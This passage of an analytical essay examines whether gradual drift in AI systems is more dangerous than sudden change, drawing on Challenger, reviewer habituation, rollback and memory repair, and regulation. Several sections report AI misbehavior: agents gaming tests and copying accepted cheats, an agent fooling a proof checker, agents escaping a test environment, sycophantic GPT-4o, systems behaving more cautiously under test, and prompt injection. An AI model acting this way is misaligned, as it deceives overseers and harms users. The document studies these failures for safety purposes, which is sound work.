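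A pause may also help. In the second experiment, after a round of unequal pay, participants could choose to receive 2.5 cents for either answer in the next round. Equal pay removed the temptation to cheat but cut what they could honestly earn from $3.20 to $2.50. More than half chose it, including five of the 15 continuous cheaters, and those who did no longer favored either side. Because participants chose for themselves, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the pause, from the equal pay, and from the kind of person who would accept it.

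Researchers could test both ideas on people who review AI systems. A reviewer who sees only today's transcripts might approve one more minor violation, but might decide differently if the screen also showed that this would be the 400th such approval since launch. This would have to be tested on reviewers because the dots experiments studied people's own cheating, and no participant in any of these experiments was judging an AI system.

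### How much of the premise survives

The argument that slow change is more dangerous assumed that people judge each step against the recent past, and that accepting one step makes the next easier to accept. This no longer has good experimental support as a general account of how people judge others' conduct. In people's own conduct, small acts can become a habit, but a series of steps can also deter people. The best comparison of gradual with sudden temptation gave one group more practice than the other, so it does not isolate the effect of gradual change.

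The argument does not depend on people being especially bad at noticing gradual change. Even an alert and honest reviewer will miss a slow change if they remember only last month's audit, because, as with any moving baseline, each comparison shows only a small difference.

The failed replication is encouraging for anyone who hopes to solve this problem by keeping records. In the jar experiment, reviewers saw every estimate directly under a photograph of the money. If a slow rise had really led people to approve a $14 estimate while looking at $10, then showing engineers an AI system's original behavior beside its current behavior might not have been enough to make them object. Because that result did not replicate, there is less reason to think people will accept a change they can see in full just because it came slowly.

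## How organizations come to accept a changed system

Keeping a record of a change doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had recorded damage to the part that failed, flight by flight, for years. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the decision to launch. In her account, each time people tolerated a departure from the design and no harm followed, that departure became the standard for judging the next one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

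### Damage to the O-rings

Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected any hot gas to touch the rings, but some did on the second flight.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | A primary ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it to the top-level review of the next flight |
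| 10th, February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded | NASA accepted possible erosion of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a test |
| 15th, January 1985 | Gas passed several primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but [...] acceptable" |
| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

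Inspectors found erosion or heating after two of the first nine flights, though they couldn't check one of the nine because its boosters sank. They found it after 12 of the next 15.

Later reviews often accepted erosion because it was within the range seen on earlier flights. Each damaged ring could widen that range, allowing the next review to accept more erosion. When a member of the Commission suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, that the limits for flight had risen with the damage, Mulloy agreed.

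But the damage itself changed abruptly rather than in small steps. The deepest erosion of a primary ring in the joints between booster segments came on the second flight. Damage later became much more common after NASA raised the air pressure in a leak test, which blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after one pressure increase, and to 88% after another. Engineers traced these increases to the leak test.

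The failure on the 17th flight triggered a launch constraint, which served as an alarm, but managers waived it. The *Challenger* record therefore shows that although the standard for what was acceptable shifted gradually, the organization got used to sudden changes in the system as well as gradual ones. This weakens the record as evidence that slow change poses a special danger.

### What 24 successes can show

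Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal accident. If every flight has the same probability p of an accident, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)²⁴. The highest accident rate that this record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12.

The record was therefore compatible with an accident every eight or nine flights.

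One more safe flight is weak evidence that the accident rate is low, because it is only 1.1 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at a rate of 10%. The full record of 24 safe flights is about ten times as likely at the lower rate, so it does provide some evidence. But NASA and Thiokol tended to reason from the latest flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

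The calculation also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. The joints between *Challenger*'s booster segments were at 31°F, while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. These joints had suffered damage on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. On the night before the launch, managers saw no pattern because they looked only at the flights with damage.

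AI agents can build up a record much faster than a shuttle. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious incident, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.1% per task. At 1,000 tasks a day, that would still allow one incident a day, but the bound keeps falling as the record grows. A long run of successes can therefore be a good reason to relax about routine work. Past successes are a much weaker reason to relax when a company releases a new model. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 26% per release, even assuming every model is equally risky.

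### Four mechanisms, and the evidence for them in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They compare *Challenger* with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find four mechanisms:

- *Production pressure* shifts the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution have to show that a system is unsafe.
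- *False assurance from prior success* treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps safety information from people who could act on it, through the ordinary division of labor.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* happens as regulators and companies become collaborators.

The Boeing case is the closest to drift in an automated system. Boeing originally designed its software to push the plane's nose down only in rare situations. During development, the company gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee.

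NASA's handling of O-ring risks is an example of structural secrecy. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis warned that cold weather made gas more likely to get past the O-rings. By the time the analysis reached the top-level review, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

The evidence about AI companies is thinner. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof has shifted at these companies as it did at NASA, but three of the four sources they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018. One is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and another is a theoretical model of an AI race. These sources explain why companies might cut corners, but they don't show where the burden of proof lies when a company decides on a release today.

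The evidence cited for the claim that each uneventful release lowers the standard for the next includes a 2021 report on the opportunities and risks of large models, published before ChatGPT was released. It also includes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another organization's systems. The incident is good evidence that agents can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that earlier successes had made OpenAI careless.

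Structural secrecy has somewhat better support, because several safety researchers have left AI companies and said publicly that products took priority over safety. Some say standards gradually fell over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong, the same pattern Vaughan described. However, people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees.

The claim about oversight is the easiest to check. AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing certified its own plane. But "erosion" may be the wrong word, because it implies that oversight was once stronger, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic.

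Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison of AI companies with NASA and Boeing. Engineers can measure an eroded O-ring, but they often can't tell whether an AI system's odd behavior is a warning or normal variation. AI companies are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was. Barkett and colleagues think awareness is not enough while the incentives stay the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

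The most useful suggestion for telling normalization from learning is to look at what happened before a company revised its safety policy. Both can lead to a revision, so a revision alone doesn't show which occurred. But learning should follow new safety information, while normalization should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Researchers could test this on the policies that companies have already published.

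### When no attack has succeeded

The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a similar argument about companies that use AI agents, in a December 2025 essay that Willison quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker hides other instructions in a web page or email (*prompt injection*). Companies still let model outputs trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, they relax their checks or drop human review, and confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

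A record without incidents is even weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle, because attackers, unlike cold weather, may hold off until a system controls something worth stealing. A record of failed attacks is stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against the company's models with its automated safety check switched on. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios tried ten times each, and if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the bound is closer to 4%. The testers had also designed the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who adapted to the newer models might do better.

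Rehberger's essay explains how companies could become complacent, but it does not measure whether they have. The best data on that concern individual users.

### Whether users' trust is earned

Users of coding agents check less as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose gradually with experience to more than 40%.

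The agent may simply have earned experienced users' trust. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some users may also have left because they didn't trust the agent, which would make the experienced group more trusting even if nobody's opinion changed.

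*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The increase tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so better models probably don't explain it. The requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. However, reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent, in which case the later code would have deserved more approvals.

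Telling earned trust from carelessness requires testing people with an action they should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers by changing the text of one permission request, partway through a coding session, to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the best evidence that people stop looking, but about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, so most of the failure was there from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement for these requests. Real users do seem able to pay attention when they think a question is worth it. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its permission requests.

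Some of the relaxation becomes a setting, which makes it hard to notice later. A user who clicks "don't ask again" no longer has to make that decision each time. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Anthropic's command-line tool had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

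Relaxed review contributes to accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically. But we can't say how much automatic approval raises the risk without knowing how many sessions that used it went well.

In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default on several plans, so the agent no longer asks those users to approve each action. The check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, so by Barkett and colleagues' test the change looks like learning rather than a company turning its users' bad habit into official policy. In the announcement, Anthropic also said that business users with the check on complete about 25% more pull requests, which is a commercial reason for the same decision.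 When safety data and commercial interest both support a change, the test can't show which one led to it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Groups of AI agents can also come to accept violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

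When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat shows agents how to cheat and suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid's other experiments help to separate these two effects. Permission alone has an effect. Among agents who had no cheat to copy but read a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw neither the sentence nor a cheat. The method matters too, because 68% of agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

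This is less clearly normalization in Vaughan's sense, which would require a lasting new standard. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none cheated on the second problem. The result looks more like imitation of permitted behavior, which mostly disappears once the context that caused it is gone.

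It also happened fast. With one model, a single accepted cheat abruptly raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Across the networks, where one planted agent cheated in every round, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, so the group changed more gradually than its members did. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, in which one agent found a way to fool the program that checked its mathematical proofs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

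Exposure may not explain all such cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents in one incident probably wouldn't have found the message board where others shared exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Not every model is susceptible, either. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

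As at NASA, objections had less effect once a violation had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one labeled as accepted.

### The problem of hindsight

The main objection to using Vaughan's idea as a forecast is that it comes from studying a disaster. Once we know how *Challenger* ended, every memo about the O-rings looks like a warning that managers should have heeded. Organizations tolerate departures from their standards all the time, and many are harmless, but investigators rarely study projects that went well as closely.

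One reply is that the warnings came before the accident. In January 1978, a memo at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said that a proper seal was needed to prevent "catastrophic failure". In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a company vice president of a possible catastrophe and loss of life. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

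This shows that the *Challenger* accident was foreseeable, but not how often normalization ends in disaster. To find that out, researchers would also have to count the memos whose warnings turned out to be wrong. Barkett and colleagues accept this and say that their cases show only how the process works.

A review of 33 studies found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, from health care to oil and gas, so the process isn't limited to famous disasters. But if it is that common and disasters are rare, most cases must end without one. Anyone arguing that slow change is more dangerous therefore can't assume that an organization that has accepted a changed AI system is heading for catastrophe. The organization has lost a chance to stop the change early, and how much harm this does depends on how much time is left to correct it.

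## Whether slow change leaves enough time to correct it

One argument that slow change leaves enough time is that it allows more checks before the damage is done. Suppose each monthly check has a 5% chance of finding a fault in an agent. If the fault takes two years to do its damage, the chance that at least one check finds it in that time is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. If it takes three months, the operator gets only three checks, and the chance falls to 14%.

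A fault that grows should also become easier to find. If a monthly check starts with a 1% chance of finding the fault, and that chance rises by one percentage point each month, the checks have a 96% chance of finding it within two years. This supports releasing AI in stages, and *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also favors small steps.

### Checks that share a blind spot

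The arithmetic applies only if each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. But monthly checks usually repeat the same tests, and a fault those tests can't detect will stay hidden however often they run.

Suppose half of all faults lie in such a blind spot, and a check has a 10% chance of finding each of the others. A single check still finds 5% of faults on average, so the two situations look the same at first.

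| Months of checks | Faults found, no blind spot | Faults found, half in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 23% |
| 24 | 71% | 46% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 50% |

With the blind spot, a fault that has survived two years of checks has a 93% chance of being one the checks can never find. Running the checks twice a month would raise the chance of finding a fault within two years only from 46% to 50%. Adding a different monthly check, with a 5% chance each time of finding a fault in the blind spot, would raise it from 46% to 81%.

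Several of OpenAI's checks missed the same problem when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, or eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and fueling their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but no test before launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later concluded that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed.

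### Why repair gets harder with time

Even if a check finds the fault, other systems may already depend on the changed behavior. Suppose an agent gradually stops sending confirmation emails, and another team writes a program that sends them instead. If engineers correct the agent, customers will get two emails.

Something similar happened in Anthropic's software, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of the company's account. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a bug in the code that chooses each token. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users.

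A fault can also spread to later models through training on an earlier model's outputs. OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, but connected it to the Nerdy personality only after launching GPT-5.4. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that had favored creature words and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training on data that contained many examples of the habit. After employees noticed the habit in GPT-5.5, OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it.

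In an agent's memory, useful and harmful lessons may end up in the same entry. A summary of last month's customer service might contain both the correct shipping rules and the idea that a refund resolves every complaint. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) points out that such summaries can combine several sources, so a system has to track dependencies to remove the harmful part without destroying useful material.

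Finally, a slow change may leave no saved version that is both well-behaved and current. For example, the operator of the agent whose violation rate climbs from 1% to 20% over 200 days might notice only on the last day. The original version breaks its rules in only 1% of tasks, but it lacks 200 days of useful learning. The version from day 100 lacks less of that learning, but it already breaks its rules in 10.5% of tasks. If the rate had instead jumped overnight on day 200, the previous day's version would have had the original 1% rate and nearly all the learning.

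### Restoring weights and restoring memory

Returning to an earlier saved version of a model's weights, called *rollback*, restores them exactly but also removes every good change made since. Removing only the harmful changes is harder. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

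But deleting a document often doesn't undo its influence either, because the agent may already have used it in summaries and plans. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models in *Forgetting Without Restarting* and found that an agent was just as likely to reveal information after its memory record was deleted as when nothing was done. When they told the agent to forget the information, a set of six probing questions still drew it out every time. Removing the information from its original source also failed, because the agent had paraphrased it in a summary. The agent still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of episodes, without ever repeating the original words.

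Yao and colleagues define successful forgetting by comparison with an imaginary twin that never saw the unwanted item. Up to the moment the item arrives, the agent and its twin are identical, so the system can keep everything from before that point. Afterwards, any step may carry the item's influence, and the system has to repeat them all without it. If the item arrived at step τ of a session that has now reached step T, then

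steps to repeat = T − τ + 1.

In a session of 1,000 steps, removing an item that arrived at step 951 requires repeating 50 steps, while removing one that arrived at step 51 requires repeating 950. Exact repair therefore takes more work when the problem is discovered late. Drift adds to this work because many small items may have contributed, and repair has to start from the earliest one. The method also assumes that the agent has done nothing irreversible in the outside world since the item arrived. If the agent learned that refunds please customers and then issued some, removing the lesson would not recover the money.

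*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. The paper's own method withdraws every affected item, then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid. It left no stale items in use, but only because it had complete records of which items came from which. After deletions, it rebuilt 22.4% of the eligible items in one set of tests and 5.1% in another, so most of those items were lost.

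A cleanup that appears to work may also fail later. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that deleted information remained retrievable, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes contamination returning from summaries, search indexes and copies. According to *Agentic Unlearning*, a model can also regenerate deleted content from its weights and write it back into memory.

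Restoring a complete earlier copy of the memory avoids most of these problems but, like restoring old weights, loses any improvements made since. The same tradeoff applies to an agent's workflow. When Shao and colleagues let a system optimize its workflow for coding, its refusal rate on risky requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and a safety instruction raised it only to 13.1%. Going back to the original one-step workflow should return the rate to 36.3%, but it would also lose the improvement in coding.

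### How long known faults lasted

Companies' own accounts give some idea of how quickly they find and repair unwanted changes.

| Change | Began | Repaired | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | About April 29, 2025 | 5 days |
| Degraded answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 days |
| Degraded answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | August 26, 2025 | September 5, 2025 | 10 days |
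| Claude Code loses track of its reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | November 2025 or earlier | Partly, from March 2026 | At least 4 months |

OpenAI could see within three days that GPT-4o was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt the same night and began the rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. It had a recent good version to return to, as operators usually do after an abrupt change.

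The 2025 faults at Anthropic were also abrupt. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) attributes them to separate bugs, the longer-lasting of which had a growing impact from August 29. According to the unofficial summary, this bug at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, a figure that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. At constant traffic, one day at that rate would have affected almost as many requests as the previous 24 days together. The fault went unnoticed longest while it was doing the least harm, which supports the optimists.

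Anthropic's evaluations missed even these abrupt faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's postmortem, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to find the bugs.

Anthropic took over a week to track down the bug in Claude Code. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Outside records helped document that spring's problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.

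The goblins are the closest of these cases to drift, and they lasted the longest. But they were harmless, so OpenAI had less reason to fix them quickly. None is pure drift, and five cases from two companies aren't enough to show that slow changes take longer to repair.

The table also leaves out slow changes that nobody has found. This would make faults seem to be found sooner than they are, even if every fault could be detected. If each fault had a 5% chance of being found each month, the average fault would take 20 months to find. But someone looking back two years after a group of faults all began would know only about those already found, which would have taken ten months on average.

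### Speed relative to correction

These difficulties suggest a third view, that the danger depends on how quickly people can respond and neither slow nor fast change is inherently worse. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* illustrates this with a car, whose stopping distance includes the distance it travels before the driver reacts. Even perfect brakes are not enough if the driver has no time to use them. Similarly, *Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues that the calendar time between two stages of AI development matters less than people's ability to influence the outcome.

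*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a timing mismatch in which important new capabilities reach users more often than developers can assess them and put safeguards in place. A company that releases an update every month but needs six weeks to review one has this problem. Its safeguards may still be adequate if existing restrictions already cover the new behavior. The gap between capability and control widens only if capability grows faster than control, which the timing mismatch alone doesn't prove.

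For a drifting system, the third view comes down to whether

time until irreversible harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to repair.

To see how the time available for correction depends on the speed of change, suppose harm becomes irreversible once behavior has moved by one unit of its normal variation. The table uses the detection formula for an ideal monitor with a fixed baseline and a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days.

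| Drift per day | Days until irreversible harm | Days until the alarm | Days left to decide and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 16 | None |
| 0.01 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 346 | 654 |

The slowest drift leaves by far the most time for correction, even if repair gets harder the longer a change goes unnoticed. If each day of undetected drift takes half a day to undo, repair takes about 37 days in the middle case, where only 25 remain, and 173 days in the slowest case, where 654 remain. But if the monitor has a moving baseline or doesn't measure the relevant behavior, it may never raise an alarm, and then the extra time doesn't help.

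Optimists and pessimists disagree less about the speed of change than about whether a working check on it exists. Slow change leaves enough time for correction if there is such a check, but not otherwise.

The speed of correction can also change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI research does, although faster progress could prompt reforms and better forecasting could help people adapt. Clymer and colleagues see a race between drift and better detectors. They compare AI agents to the citizens of an authoritarian country who turn against the government about once a decade, while the government spends 10% of national income looking for rebels. The country might stay loyal for a long time, but only if its detection methods keep up with the ways rebels hide.

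### Safeguards against slow change

A *frozen test set* is a fixed collection of tasks that an operator gives to every version of a system. It is easy to reuse, and it lets the operator compare this month's score with one from two years ago. But it keeps missing whatever it originally left out. An agent that starts handling payments a year after approval will get no payment tasks from the original set. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also warns that a system that keeps learning may learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them. Operators can delay this by keeping some tasks in reserve, but each one becomes less useful once the system has seen it.

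Operators can run the first approved version beside the current one on a sample of today's requests. This covers new uses and shows how much behavior has changed since approval. It also doubles the computing needed for those requests, and someone has to keep the old model, memory and tools working. People then have to judge which differences are improvements. After a few years, the old version may lack so much recent knowledge that nearly every answer differs, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

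Re-testing on a schedule treats an approval as something that expires. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that developers state how long an evaluation remains valid, and that too much drift from the evaluated version should automatically trigger a new one. A time limit is simple to enforce, but it treats a system that has barely changed the same as one that has changed completely. A limit on accumulated change fixes that problem but requires a good measure of change. Suppose the limit is five percentage points of total movement in the violation rate. An agent whose rate rises one point one day and falls one point the next will reach the limit within a week, even though its rate stays within one point of where it started. Limiting only the net difference from the approved version avoids these unnecessary tests. Either limit can miss a change in behavior that the violation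 rate doesn't reflect.

An agent can also let its memories expire. If it deletes each entry after 90 days, a single bad episode can't directly influence it after that. But it also forgets useful lessons at the same rate and has to learn them again. Expiry is also weak against habits that keep producing new entries. An agent that keeps offering refunds will keep storing new successes, so the habit can survive long after the entry for the first refund has expired. As with deletion, summaries of expired entries may remain unless the system removes those too.

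After its problems in 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its coding product less intelligent. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before wider release. These measures delay improvements, but they limit how many users a bad update reaches. They also give slow effects some time to appear, though a two-week soak period won't reveal a habit that takes six months to develop.

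The reminders that reduced goal drift in experiments take less effort than any of these safeguards, but an operator still needs to test whether they work.

### Rules for many small changes

Medical device regulators have dealt with accumulating small changes for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer may make some changes to a device that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared without applying again. Under FDA guidance from the 1990s, the manufacturer must compare each changed device with the most recently cleared one. This baseline stays fixed between clearances, so a series of small changes doesn't escape review just because each differs little from the one before. The FDA later replaced that guidance without intending significant policy changes. The new version says manufacturers should assess multiple changes both separately and together, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's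 *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*. ODT's *Regulatory Perspectives* uses "device creep" for the problem that arises when manufacturers view each change individually.

The sycophantic GPT-4o shows why the combined effect of changes matters. OpenAI had tested several adjustments that each looked beneficial on its own, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

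For AI-enabled devices, US law also allows *predetermined change control plans*. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application for each. In its guidance on these plans, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider the collective effect of all the planned changes. These plans work best for changes that someone can foresee, such as retraining on new images, and help less with behavior that nobody planned.

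The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. The definition refers to a single change, so it is not entirely clear whether a long series of updates would count if each one seems to leave compliance intact.

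Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 explicitly counted small changes together. It called for a full assessment after a large enough gain in capability, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The rule concerned dangerous capabilities, so the way a model used its existing abilities could have changed gradually without triggering an assessment under this rule. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

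OpenAI and Anthropic focused on individual changes when they responded to their own incidents. OpenAI promised in 2025 to explicitly approve a model's behavior before every launch and said there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Anthropic promised in 2026 to run a broad set of tests for every change to its coding product's system prompt. Both measures should catch more bad updates, but neither company promised to compare new versions with one from a year earlier.
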